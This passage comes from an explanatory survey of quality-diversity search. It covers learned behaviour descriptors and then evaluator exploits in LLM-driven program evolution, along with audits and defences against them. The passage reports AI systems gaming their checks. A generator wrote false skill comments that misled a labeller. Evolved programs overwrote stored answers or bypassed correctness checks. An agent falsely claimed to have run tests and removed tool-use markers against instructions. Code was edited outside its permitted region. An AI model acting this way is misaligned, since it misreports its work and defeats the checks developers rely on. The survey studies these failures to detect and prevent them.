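4. Use those two numbers as the descriptor and run MAP-Elites.
5. After 10%, 25% and 50% of the run, ask about solutions from the current archive, adjust the projection and sort the archive into niches again.

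Each of the four rounds of questions uses a quarter of the judgment budget. The later rounds matter because random solutions are mostly bad, and the features that distinguish bad solutions from one another may not distinguish good ones.

Suppose the evaluator has answered that $x_1$ is more like $x_2$ than $x_3$, and let $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ be their projected positions. The triplet loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\left(0,\ m + D(z_1, z_2) - D(z_1, z_3)\right),$$

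where $D$ is distance and $m$ is a margin chosen in advance. The loss is zero once $x_3$ is farther from $x_1$ than $x_2$ is, by at least $m$. Otherwise, training adjusts the projection to bring $x_1$ and $x_2$ closer together and move $x_1$ and $x_3$ apart.

In an invented example, the measurements are body height and how far the robot leans during the trial, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For simplicity, the projection produces one number instead of two. It starts with a weight of 1 on height and 0.2 on lean, and the margin is 0.1. An evaluator who watches the three robots says the tall tower is more like the short tower than the third robot, since both towers fall over.

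| Robot | Height | Lean | Position before | Position after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$: tall tower that topples | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.33 |
| $x_2$: short tower that topples | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| $x_3$: tall walker | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Before training, the towers are 0.60 apart, and the tall tower and the walker are 0.28 apart. The loss is $0.1 + 0.60 - 0.28 = 0.42$. One training step with a step size of 0.5 lowers the weight on height to 0.75 and raises the weight on lean to 0.65. The distances become 0.45 and 0.66, and the loss falls to zero. If each niche is 0.5 wide, the tall tower and the walker could have shared a niche before the step, in which case the tower would have displaced the walker. After the step, they are too far apart to share a niche.

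The projection can only combine the measurements it receives. If those measurements had been height and colour, no choice of weights would have captured the evaluator's reason for the answer.

### Results on an arm, a maze and generated images

Ding and colleagues first tested the method on two tasks with a known right answer. A simulated arm with ten joints had to reach as many points as possible while bending its joints evenly, and a simulated robot had to reach different places in a maze. In these searches, a program rather than a person answered each question by comparing the true end positions, 1,000 times for the arm and 200 for the maze.

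The next table gives QD-scores on a scale from 0 to 100, all calculated on a grid of true positions. AURORA, which learns its descriptor without any judgments, had four versions, and the table shows the best of the four in each column.

| Method | Arm, all solutions found | Arm, final archive | Maze, all solutions found | Maze, final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |
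| Judgments collected only at the start | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| QDHF | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| True position as the descriptor | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Over the whole run, QDHF found nearly as good a range of solutions as a search that used the true positions, but the final archive, which is what users receive, had lost many of them. In the maze, the final archive's QD-score was about half that of the search using true positions, and no better than the simpler methods' scores. A learned grid can put two distant places in the same niche, and the archive then keeps only one of the robots that reached them.

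Because the judgments were simulated, these experiments show that the method can recover a known descriptor from comparisons, but not whether a person's sense of similarity makes a good descriptor. The team also flipped some of the judgments in the arm task at random to imitate careless evaluators. Flipping 5% made little difference, and even with 20% flipped, QDHF beat AURORA and the version that collected all its judgments at the start. However, random mistakes partly cancel out, whereas a difference that every evaluator overlooked would also be missing from the learned projection.

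For images, Ding and colleagues searched for varied outputs from the generator Stable Diffusion. They scored each image with CLIP, the model that rates how well an image matches a caption. The 10,000 judgments came from DreamSim, a model trained on people's answers to 20,000 similar questions. For comparison, they generated the same number of random images and kept those with the highest CLIP scores.

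The QDHF images had about the same CLIP scores as the other set and were farther apart on average, at 0.517 compared with 0.405. But DreamSim both guided the search and measured those distances, so a blind test with people is better evidence. For each of 100 prompts, 50 people compared the two sets of images. They found the QDHF set more varied in 66.7% of comparisons and the other set in 24.8%, and they preferred the QDHF set by 58.4% to 31.9%.

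A second test used prompts that describe two objects, such as "a brown car and a red clock". In the generated images, the clock's red often spread to the car, and such images could still get high CLIP scores. The more varied QDHF set for this prompt included correct pictures. Across 100 prompts of this kind, people judged the QDHF set more accurate in 52.8% of comparisons and the other set in 40.6%. Variety helped work around the flaw in the score, although someone still had to pick out the correct images.

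*Diversity from Human Feedback* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar method, developed at the same time. It uses judgments of which two of three solutions are most alike and which two differ most, and it did better than QDHF in the paper's tests. The paper leaves open how to handle people who disagree about what counts as similar.

### Axes learned from recorded behaviour

Grillotti and Cully's AURORA, the method in the table, records raw sensor data for each solution, such as camera images or the path of an object, and trains an autoencoder on it. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the input from them. Those numbers become the solution's descriptor. AURORA alternates between searching and retraining the network on the current archive, and each retraining changes the descriptor of every stored solution. Retraining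 becomes less frequent as the archive settles, for example at iterations 10, 30, 60, 100 and 150.

In three simulated robot tasks, AURORA performed about as well as searches with hand-made descriptors, and its solutions varied in more respects. Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues (2022), in *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery*, also found that replacing the hand-made descriptor with AURORA's reduced performance very little. Ding and colleagues' results for the arm were much less favourable, so the quality of the learned descriptor seems to depend heavily on the task and the data.

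An autoencoder keeps the information that helps most in rebuilding its input, which isn't necessarily what matters to the designer. Suppose the input is video of walking robots under a changing sky. The sky's brightness affects half the pixels and a foot sinking into the floor affects only a few, so the descriptor would probably record the brightness. The same exploit could then fill several niches by appearing under different skies.

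AutoQD starts from what the controller does instead of what a camera records. It looks at how often a controller visits each combination of a state (such as the positions and speeds of the joints) and an action. Under standard assumptions, two controllers that behave differently always differ in these frequencies. AutoQD summarizes them in a long vector:

$$\psi = \frac{1-\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\phi(s_{i,0}, a_{i,0}) + \gamma\,\phi(s_{i,1}, a_{i,1}) + \gamma^2\,\phi(s_{i,2}, a_{i,2}) + \cdots\right].$$

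Here $n$ is the number of trials, $s_{i,t}$ and $a_{i,t}$ are the state and action at time $t$ of trial $i$, and $\phi$ maps each state and action pair to a fixed set of random wave-like features. The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later moments less weight. The distance between two such vectors approximates the difference between two controllers' behaviour. AutoQD finds the few directions in which the archive's vectors vary most, uses them as the descriptor and updates them as the archive grows.

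Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tested this on six simulated robots, with three runs each. The table gives QD-scores in units of 10,000, computed after sorting every method's solutions into the same grid of hand-made features.

| Robot | AutoQD | Search with the hand-made features | AURORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 361.4 | 182.6 | 5.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 30.8 | 24.9 | 11.4 |
| Hopper | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
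| Swimmer | 21.3 | 11.1 | 8.1 |
| Walker2d | 18.4 | 11.4 | 7.7 |
| BipedalWalker | 6.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

AutoQD scored highest on all six grids, even against a search that used the grid's own features. The greater variety of movements may have provided better stepping stones.

A learned descriptor can still favor variety that isn't useful. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, AutoQD's archive contained many controllers that slid forward with tiny joint movements. Its Vendi score was 5.3, compared with 3.4 for the hand-made features. On a version of the score that also takes quality into account, AutoQD scored lower, at 1.35 compared with 2.07. Sliding was slow, so the low scores revealed the problem. If a flaw in the simulated friction had made sliding fast, the same descriptor could have filled the archive with high-scoring variations on it. For Walker2d, the descriptor gave too much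 weight to the feet, and the search missed gaits that lift the whole leg.

AutoQD also gives higher-scoring controllers more influence when it chooses directions, so that the descriptor reflects differences among good solutions. This helps when the scores are sound, but if the highest scorers are exploits, the descriptor will increasingly reflect differences among exploits. For example, if the highest scorers are towers that topple over, the archive might end up sorted by how the towers fall, with all the walkers crowded into a few niches.

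All these methods compress behaviour into a few numbers because a grid with many features has too many niches. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, avoid the compression by doing without a grid. Their algorithm adjusts a fixed number of solutions to maximize

$$\sum_{n} f_n - \sum_{i<j} \sqrt{f_i f_j}\, \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert b_i - b_j\rVert^2}{\gamma^2}\right),$$

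where $f_n$ is the score of solution $n$, $b_n$ is its descriptor and $\gamma$ now sets how far apart solutions have to be. The first sum rewards high scores, and the second penalizes good solutions for being close together. In one test, the algorithm searched for pictures of a detective from a noir film that varied in seven features at once. More features make it less likely that the descriptor omits the one that would separate an exploit from the rest. However, CLIP measured both the features and the score in this test, so an image that fooled CLIP could gain on both counts.

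### Axes judged by a language model

For text, designers can name the features they want and have a language model judge them. Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, did this for short opinion pieces about eating vegetables and for stories about a spy and a politician. They asked a model whether each opinion piece was positive or negative, and used the probabilities of the two answers to place the piece on a scale with 20 niches. They placed stories the same way between romance and horror, or between a happy and a tragic ending. Language models also wrote the new texts and scored their quality.

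To check the model's labels, two readers independently labeled each text in a sample without knowing which method had produced it. The model agreed with a reader's label 73% of the time, as often as the two readers agreed with each other. When both readers agreed, the model matched their label 82% of the time. The readers were members of the research team and selected colleagues.

Adding worked examples to the model's instructions made its labels worse. For stories sorted by genre, agreement with the readers fell from 80% without examples to 50–67% with them. But the readers rated the resulting stories more highly when the model had four or eight examples, so a designer who checked only story quality would have missed that the map had become less reliable.

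The search clearly beat every alternative when the model judged the texts, but the difference was smaller when the readers judged them. Bradley and colleagues calculated a QD-score from the readers' ratings and labels for five texts per archive, and the search averaged 0.772. Repeatedly prompting a language model with the same three example texts, without any search, reached 0.767. Five texts are too few to reflect all the extra coverage, but the result is a reason to discount a QD-score when the same model guides the search and grades the results.

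In a further experiment, the language model GPT-4 wrote poems and sorted them into 25 niches, one for each pairing of five genres with five tones. It also rated each poem from 1 to 10. The search reached a QD-score of 130, compared with 76 for 200 poems written without guidance. A version of the search that told GPT-4 which genre and tone to aim for scored higher, but directly requesting poems in randomly chosen genres and tones worked just as well. When a model can produce every named category on request, naming the categories may provide most of the benefit.

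The search also explores only the features someone has named. When Bradley and colleagues sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero at the expense of how the two characters interacted. They suggested asking language models to propose the features too, much as Garrabé and colleagues later did for robots.

### False labels in an archive of programming puzzles

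*Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes ACES, a system in which a model's labels were exploited. ACES writes puzzles in Python. Each puzzle is a short program that checks whether an answer is correct. In one puzzle, for example, the answer is the digits of $8^{88}$ cut into strings of eight. The descriptor is the combination of programming skills that a puzzle requires, such as recursion or string manipulation. ACES repeats the following steps.

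1. Choose a target combination of skills at random.
2. Take one puzzle from each of the three nearest occupied niches as examples.
3. Ask a language model, the generator, for new puzzles that require the target skills.
4. Have a solver model attempt each puzzle 50 times. Discard the puzzle if every attempt fails, and otherwise give it a score of 100 times the share of failures.
5. Have another model, the labeller, list the skills that the puzzle requires, and store the puzzle under that list.

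Rainbow Teaming filed each prompt under the category it had asked for, whereas ACES had a second model, the labeller, examine each puzzle as an independent check. This check failed in early experiments because the generator wrote simple, generic puzzles and listed the requested skills in the accompanying descriptions, and the labeller copied those lists.

Dharna and colleagues report that this happened in an ablation, a test that removes part of a system to measure how much it contributes. The archive started with only three puzzles. The generator put detailed but false comments at the top of its code, for instance describing a puzzle as requiring tree traversal when the code was a simple script that had nothing to do with trees. Most of the niches filled up, and the archive appeared to hold a wide range of sophisticated problems.

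Naming the requested skills in a comment is an easy way for the generator to appear to comply, and it requires no aim to deceive. The habit then spread through the archive because ACES picks niches at random, rather than individual puzzles. A puzzle alone in a rare niche serves as an example every time ACES draws on that niche, while one that shares its niche with 49 others serves, on average, one time in 50. Falsely labelled puzzles tended to land in rare niches, so the generator saw them often and imitated their comments.

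The score did not prevent this, because it measured difficulty and the false comments changed only the niche. The simple puzzles landed in niches with few or no rivals, so they could enter the archive with low scores. The score itself was hard to fake, since the solver attempted each puzzle and a Python interpreter checked the answers.

The remedy was to withhold the generator's claims from the labeller. Dharna and colleagues report that the labeller then received only the Python code, without the comments. In the published version of ACES, the labeller also receives a description of the puzzle, but a model writes that description from the finished puzzle, without being told which skills the generator was asked for.

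The labels still contained errors after the comments were hidden. Pourcel and colleagues checked them against their own hand labels for 60 puzzles. Of the skills the labeller listed, 71% were correct, and it found 75% of the skills that were needed. A puzzle typically has two or three labels. If errors were independent, every label would be correct for about half the puzzles with two labels ($0.71^2 \approx 0.50$) and about a third of those with three ($0.71^3 \approx 0.36$). Most mistakes were near misses, such as labelling a puzzle as a set problem because its code used Python's `set` function.

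In case the corrected system was still producing puzzles that misled its labeller, Pourcel and colleagues also measured the puzzles' variety with other models that had not been used in the search. ACES still produced more varied puzzles than the alternatives. One alternative had used such a model to define its niches, and its puzzles scored as varied under that model but much less so under another. Checking the descriptor with a separate model is the same precaution as checking scores with an independent evaluator. It would fail if the second model's input also included the misleading comments.

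The published system filled about 700 of its 21,700 niches, or 3%. Dharna and colleagues describe a version with ten skills instead of 20, so the two coverage figures aren't comparable. Even so, an archive that starts with three puzzles and soon fills most of its niches is suspicious, because many combinations of skills are hard to fit into one short puzzle.

### What people can and cannot see

A person who watches a robot fall over won't be misled by a comment in its code. Krčah's jumping creatures exploited the scoring but looked absurd on screen. QDHF could use such visual judgments, because if people consistently judge falling and walking to be different, the learned descriptor will separate them. People who judge programs by reading them are easier to mislead. Someone comparing three puzzles in a hurry might rely on the comments, as the labeller did, and none of these experiments tested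 whether people would have done better.

Other exploits aren't visible. Two gaits can look identical even though one depends on a simulated motor stronger than the real one. A still picture of a robot's final position doesn't show how it got there. In Ding and colleagues' maze, the simulated judgments compared only final positions, so two robots that reached the same place by different routes counted as the same. More judgments of the same kind wouldn't have helped the projection separate a robot that drove around a wall from one that slipped through it.

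The question also limits what evaluators can report. If all three solutions on the screen are toppling towers, the evaluator still has to say which two are more alike, and even an honest answer trains the projection to distinguish one toppling tower from another. The evaluator may notice that none of the robots can walk, but the triplet loss has no term for that observation.

Evaluators also see few of the solutions that the search produces. The arm experiment evaluated 100,000 solutions, and 1,000 questions with three solutions each can cover at most 3% of them. The maze experiment evaluated 200,000, and its 200 questions covered at most 0.3%. In QDHF, evaluators also answer their last questions halfway through the run. If an exploit first appears after that, the archive sorts it with a projection that no one has checked against it.

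Using a model such as DreamSim to answer the questions removes the limit on how many can be asked, but the search can exploit the model's errors. The model may rate two images as different when they look the same to a person, and the search can then fill separate niches with what is really one picture. People would have to answer some of the later questions to catch this. They could also have a third option, "something is wrong here", to flag solutions that don't do the task. The triplet loss can't use that answer, but the designer could inspect the flagged solutions and write a constraint against whatever they have in common.

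## Archives of programs written by language models

ACES, the puzzle generator in the previous section, belongs to a family of systems in which a language model writes programs and an archive keeps the best ones. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. OpenEvolve is a popular open-source reproduction of it. An evolved program can exploit an evaluator in more ways than a gait can, because the program often runs on the same computer as the scoring code and can sometimes interfere with it.

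### MAP-Elites with a language model

*Record-Remix-Replay* (Nichols, Parasyris and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve as versions of MAP-Elites in which a language model replaces random mutation. A language model can rewrite a program so that it still runs, whereas random changes to the program's text usually break it.

1. Choose a parent program from the archive.
2. Write a prompt that contains the task, the parent's code and several other elites as examples.
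3. Ask a language model for an improved version, either as a list of edits or as a complete program.
4. Run the new program and score it, often with a quick test first and a longer one for programs that pass.
5. Work out its niche from features such as its length and how much it differs from other programs, and store it if it wins that niche.

According to *GAE* (Chen and Cheng, 2026), OpenEvolve picks the examples separately from the parent, from among the highest-scoring elites. It also runs several archives in parallel, called islands, and periodically copies good programs between them.

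The grid's contribution to the results isn't settled. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared two kinds of MAP-Elites grid with a plain list of the highest scorers, and beat AlphaEvolve's results only with a grid. But Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, used islands without a grid and slightly exceeded AlphaEvolve's score on a circle-packing problem.

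### How an exploit spreads

Basic MAP-Elites ignores scores when it chooses parents, but program-search systems usually favour high scorers. In *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), choosing parents with score-dependent weights worked better on every task than always choosing the best program or always starting from the original one. However, favouring high scorers also gives a high-scoring exploit many more offspring.

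Ishibashi and colleagues ran OpenEvolve with its official settings, which draw 70% of parents from the top fifth of programs by score. Each island held at most five programs, so the top fifth of a full island was a single program. If that program were an exploit, it would be the parent 70% of the time, and each of the other four would be the parent 7.5% of the time. Under uniform selection, each program would be the parent 20% of the time.

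An exploit can spread even when it isn't the parent. In the same experiments, each prompt also showed the top three programs by score and two more for variety. An exploit that outscored every legitimate program would therefore appear in every prompt for its island, and the language model could copy the trick into a legitimate parent. This lets the trick pass between unrelated programs, much as false comments spread through the puzzle archive, whereas with random mutation only the exploit's descendants can inherit it.

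Islands slow the spread of an exploit only until the next exchange between them. Nichols and colleagues describe a common scheme that replaces the weaker half of each island's programs with a top program from another island. If the other island has an exploit, it is likely to be that top program, and the programs it replaces may well solve the task as intended.

### An audit of 600 program searches

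Oved, Pony and colleagues examined the logs of 600 runs to find out how much evolution helps (*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, October 2026). The runs covered five tasks and three search systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, with 40 runs of 200 steps for each combination of task and system. For comparison, the team had the same language model write 8,000 programs per task from the task description alone, without an archive.

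Some of the highest-scoring programs hadn't done their task, so the team ran them again and checked their output directly. Three of the five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the work. The last column of the table is evolution's best score divided by that of independent sampling, so 1 means evolution did no better.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this | Evolution's advantage before and after the check |
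|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling database transactions | a schedule with 3 of the 300 transactions | 3 of 120 | AdaEvolve 5.06 → 1.02, OpenEvolve 1.14 → 1.02 |
| Broadcasting data between cloud regions | a plan that sends no data | 2 of 113 | changed by less than 0.1% |
| Broadcasting data between cloud regions | a plan that misstates its own price | 2 of 113 | EvoX 1.08 → 1.05 |
| Serving a language model to users | a server that answers 2% of requests | 22 of 120 | excluded before scoring |
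| Two geometry puzzles | nothing | 0 of 120 each | no change |

The scheduling exploit kept one transaction in every hundred and scored 21,277, as did the exploit in *Evolution or Illusion?*. The best schedules without the exploit scored about 4,400. Only three runs in 120 ended with the exploit as their highest-scoring program, but a user normally keeps the highest-scoring program from all the runs, so one such run is enough to produce a false result.

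In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all the programs written had the exploit's score. When the team tried to score each run by its best program that did not use the exploit, they had to drop three runs because the exploit filled the entire upper part of the archive.

Only some of this evidence concerns QD grids. OpenEvolve uses a MAP-Elites grid, although Oved and colleagues describe it only as islands plus an archive. They say that EvoX evolves its own rule for selecting programs and that AdaEvolve is an adaptive variant, but they don't say whether either uses a grid. AdaEvolve had the fivefold advantage that disappeared. The clearest result for a QD system comes from OpenEvolve, whose advantage on the scheduling task fell from 14% to 2%. The run with 69 copies could have come from OpenEvolve or AdaEvolve, but not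 from EvoX, because all 40 of EvoX's best schedules placed every transaction.

These figures also correct for the number of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Each evolutionary attempt used about six times as many tokens as an independent one because its prompt included the parent program and others from the archive. After both corrections, evolution's lead was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and system. In the other three, all on one geometry puzzle, it was 23% to 28%.

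The results also depended on the model that wrote the programs. The main runs used gpt-5-mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of the best schedules skipped a transaction, and evolution's average lead on the three systems tasks was 30%.

### Programs that interfere with their evaluator

The scheduling exploit returned a schedule that the scorer rated incorrectly, but other programs have altered the test itself. FunSearch, a predecessor of AlphaEvolve, evolved short programs for mathematical problems and found larger solutions to the well-known cap set problem. Alex Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, told Dharna and colleagues that it also found where the correct answer was stored in the computer's memory and changed it to one that was easier to match. The evaluator compared each program's output with that stored answer.

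Novikov listed several milder tricks. Some programs changed their input data or shared variables. Others returned complex numbers where the scoring code was written for real ones, or returned identical vectors, which triggered special cases in the score. Novikov thought a search over program code was probably more prone to such exploits than a search over more restricted objects.

Sakana AI had a similar problem in February 2025 with its AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves GPU code and draws on an archive of earlier successes. The company announced very large speedups, but users who tested the code soon found that some were false. Sakana AI later acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some programs avoid the check for correct results.

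*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes coding agents that rewrite their own code. Its archive, which isn't a MAP-Elites grid, also keeps weaker agents as possible stepping stones if they still work. Some agents falsely claimed to have run tests, so the team scored agents on avoiding such claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect tool use, despite instructions to leave them alone.

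### A deleted slice in a memory-saving program

In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced an exploit to a few characters of code in a system that does use MAP-Elites. A language model stores information about every token of its prompt in a memory called the KV cache, which grows large for long texts. The team used OpenEvolve to write programs that choose which tokens to discard from the cache. They scored each program by the language model's accuracy on a set of long-text tests after the program had discarded tokens.

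In two of four runs, the best program scored 95.6 when it was supposed to discard 88% of the cache. This was suspiciously close to the model's score of 95.7 with nothing discarded, so the researchers checked which tokens the programs kept and found that they had kept every token.

The original code used a sorting function that moves the $k$ most important tokens to the end of a list, followed by `[-k:]`, which keeps only the last $k$. The language model had deleted `[-k:]`, so the program returned the whole list. The evaluator never counted the tokens. When the team restored the deleted code, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. The best hand-designed methods in the same comparison scored about 70, so evolution had not improved on existing methods in either run.

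The same exploit displaced an honest program in a longer run. At step 1,073, the best program scored 90.51 on the first stage of testing and 90.70 on the second. At step 1,264, a program without the `[-k:]` instruction scored 96.06 and 95.61. The archive ranked programs by a weighted average that counted the second stage three times as much as the first, which gives the honest program 90.7 and the exploit 95.7. Poudel and colleagues report that the search did not retain the honest program, and they took the run's reported result from their records of step 1,073.

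The deleted instruction was in a part of the program that the language model was not supposed to edit. Comments in the code marked the editable region, and the team had assumed that OpenEvolve would enforce this limit. But OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't mention the comments, and OpenEvolve applied edits anywhere in the file. An earlier edit in the same run had cut a protected data structure from 22 fields to 5.

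### Length and code similarity as axes

The archive in the KV-cache study sorted programs by length and by the difference between their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarizes a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. Nichols and colleagues name lines of code and distance from other programs as common axes for such archives. *LoongFlow* (2025) gives the example of length and cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of separate paths through a program.

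Deleting `[-k:]` removes only five characters, so the exploit has almost the same length and embedding as its honest parent. In an archive with these axes, it will usually land in the parent's niche and replace the parent.

An exploit can also occur in a program of any length. Language models tend to leave most of a program in place when they edit it, so adding an exploit tends to keep a long program long and a short one short. Complexity has the same weakness, because it counts even branches that the program never reaches. In an invented example based on the scheduling task, the archive has one niche for short programs and one for long programs.

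| Program | Lines | Transactions scheduled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scheduler | 60 | 300 | 4,200 |
| Simple scheduler that stops early | 61 | 3 | 21,277 |
| Elaborate scheduler | 180 | 300 | 4,400 |
| Elaborate scheduler that stops early | 181 | 3 | 21,277 |

The programs that stop early win both niches. If the archive had one niche for programs that schedule fewer than half of the transactions and another for the rest, a program that stops early would win the first and the elaborate scheduler would win the second. A designer could then discard the exploit and use the scheduler. As with the sinking feet earlier, a designer who thought of measuring how many transactions are scheduled could just reject incomplete schedules. But general measurements of the output, such as its size or the number of inputs it covers, might separate an exploit that nobody had predicted from legitimate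 solutions.

The 69 copies in the audit all differed as text, so an archive sorted by text could have counted them as diverse. *ShinkaEvolve* uses embeddings to filter out new programs that are too similar to existing ones, and can also have a language model judge novelty. An embedding filter might have rejected the KV-cache exploit as a near-copy of its parent, but it would also reject a legitimate five-character fix. It would be less likely to reject an exploit that the model had rewritten from scratch.

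Some systems sort programs by behavior. *TabDAG* (2026), which evolves ways of preparing data tables for a predictive model, measures how sharply the predictions change when the inputs change slightly, and how much they change when all the inputs shift. Two programs with different code but similar responses can then share a niche, so rewritten copies of one exploit would compete for a few places instead of filling the archive. However, these measures were designed for variety, and would separate exploits from legitimate programs only if the two responded differently to such changes.

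### Staged tests, held-out data and re-execution

OpenEvolve's staged testing is mainly meant to save computing time. In Poudel and colleagues' longest run, only about 12% of the programs passed the tests and entered the archive. But both stages measured accuracy without counting the tokens, so the exploit passed both with a higher score than the legitimate program.

Tests on held-out data, which the search hasn't used, have a similar limit. They can detect a program fitted to the particular cases in the search, but they miss a program that discards nothing, because it does equally well on new texts, just as the scheduling exploit works on any workload. Held-out tests are still worth running, and many teams don't run them thoroughly. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026), which keeps separate data for the search and for the final test, cites an audit of 27 self-improving systems for recommendation and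 ranking. None of them reported how much their results varied over several sessions on a sealed test set.

Re-execution worked in the scheduling task because Oved and colleagues added a new check that counted the transactions. They went through each run in order and re-executed a program only if its score would have beaten the best valid score so far, which took about six re-executions per run instead of 200.

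Running a program again doesn't expose every exploit. The cheating broadcast plans supplied their own network data, and the simulator calculated the price from it, so a second run gave the same false price. The researchers had to compare each plan's network with the real one. An audit after the search also can't change which programs became parents. Oved and colleagues suggest recording, during the search, how much of the task each program completes, which would have removed the need to run incomplete programs again.

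### Checking the output before storing a program

Poudel and colleagues closed their loophole by checking each program's output before scoring it. A program that chooses individual tokens must return exactly the permitted number of positions, with no repeats and none outside the text. A program that breaks these rules counts as invalid rather than getting a low score, so it can't enter the archive.

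The drops from 95.6 to 68.2 and 27.0 show how much of the two scores was false. The team corrected and re-tested the finished programs but did not repeat the searches, so the results don't show what a search with the check in place from the start would have found. The audit provides indirect evidence that built-in checks keep exploits out. Both geometry puzzles had scorers that validated the output, and none of their 240 runs ended with an exploit as the best program, though geometry may also be easier to validate than a cloud service.

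A check is reliable only if the evolved program can't alter it. FunSearch's evaluator was strict, comparing each output with the right answer, but the program could change that answer. Poudel and colleagues recommend that OpenEvolve reject any edit outside the marked region, which they estimate would take about ten lines of code. Rejecting such edits would have blocked the exploit in their long run.

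### A second agent that reviews programs

In May 2026, Ishibashi and colleagues used a second language model agent in their system, Vesper, to find exploits, instead of an output check, which has to specify what valid output looks like. After a program gets its score, the second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs it flags as exploits can't become parents.

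The team tested this on a puzzle in which 26 circles must fit inside a square without overlapping, and the score is the sum of their radii. Each setting had two runs with the same token budget. For the runs without a reviewer, the team removed scores above 3 afterwards, since the best known packings reach about 2.636.

| Model that wrote the programs | Reviewer | Programs per run | Flagged | Best valid score |
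|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | no | 452 | not checked | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | no | 110 | not checked | 2.63586 |

Without the reviewer, the stronger model's highest recorded score was above ten billion. The reviewer kept such programs out. Ishibashi and colleagues write that detection improved the stronger model's results, but its best valid packing in their table scores the same with and without the reviewer. In a second pair of settings, where agents could also consult a database of past attempts, the stronger model did slightly worse with the reviewer (2.63110) than without it (2.63599). Reviewing left fewer tokens for writing programs, and it had no benefit for the weaker model, which produced no exploits.

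Surprisingly, exploits with enormous scores didn't ruin the search when they were allowed to become parents. The good packings may have appeared before the exploits did, or the agents may have been capable enough to solve the puzzle from any parent. Two runs per setting are too few to tell which explanation is right. Removing scores above 3 depended on knowing roughly how good a packing can be, and for an open problem nobody may know where to set that limit. A reviewer would be more useful there, although the experiment didn't measure how many exploits the reviewer missed or how many legitimate programs it flagged.

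The stronger model's programs were flagged more often, and the rate rose to 16.6% when agents could consult the database. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models need more checking. The comparison covers only two models and one puzzle, but it fits with the agents' access to the project. They could read and edit files, and each started from a copy that included the evaluation code. The models in Oved and colleagues' audit wrote code without that access, and the audit's circle-packing scorer, which validated its output, let no exploits through.

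*Frontis-MA1* (2026) trains a model to do machine-learning engineering. The team noticed that training stalled on hard tasks because the model was cheating, for example by shuffling the sample answers and submitting them. A judge model now inspects each program before it runs, and any program it flags gets a reward of −0.5 without being run. The system's evolutionary search improves and recombines only programs with positive rewards, which would exclude flagged ones. But its debugging step starts from programs with zero or negative rewards. If a flagged program is stored with its −0.5, the debugging step could select it and produce a repaired version or a better-disguised exploit.

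## Whether diversity pressure multiplies the exploits found

In the worst program search that Oved and colleagues audited, the 69 highest-scoring programs all cheated in the same way, so they could be counted as 69 exploits or as one. The choice matters when judging the worry that QD, by searching for many different solutions, will also find many different exploits. That worry combines three claims: that an archive stores more exploits than an ordinary optimizer returns, that it finds more distinct kinds of exploit, and that rewarding diversity creates exploits the search would otherwise have had no reason to use.

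### How many exploits an archive stores

Almost by definition, an archive can store more exploits than an ordinary optimizer, because it can return one per niche while the optimizer returns only one in total. The count also depends on the grid, since a finer grid stores more copies of the same exploit.

The share of exploits matters more to a user than their number. The earlier archive with 12 toppling towers also held 88 walking robots. But a program that picks from the archive by score is worse off than a person who browses it, because the towers have the 12 highest scores and the program might try several of them before it reaches a walker.

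Counting exploits also ignores how much each one gains. A recent study of models that grade mathematical reasoning shows that this can make the count misleading.

### Fooling a model that grades reasoning

Language models often solve mathematics problems in written steps. A process reward model scores each step, and developers use the scores to choose between solutions or to train other models. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Ibne Farabi Shihab and Fariya Afrin, August 2026) uses MAP-Elites to look for edits that make a correct solution wrong but raise its score.

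Let $q(x)$ be 1 if the final answer of solution $x$ is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let $S(x)$ be the grader's score for the whole solution, from 0 to 1. If an edit $\tau$ turns $x$ into $\tau(x)$, its exploit gain is

$$\ell(x,\tau) = \mathbf{1}\left[q(x)=1,\ q(\tau(x))=0\right] \times \max\left(0,\ S(\tau(x)) - S(x)\right).$$

The first factor is 1 if the edit changed a right answer into a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. Any edit with a gain above zero counts as an exploit. A wrong solution that the grader merely overrates doesn't qualify, because the edit has to raise the score while making the solution worse. An optimizer trained against this grader would be rewarded for such edits.

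The archive had 25 niches, one for each combination of five types of edit and five magnitudes.

| Type of edit | What it does | What the magnitude sets |
|---|---|---|
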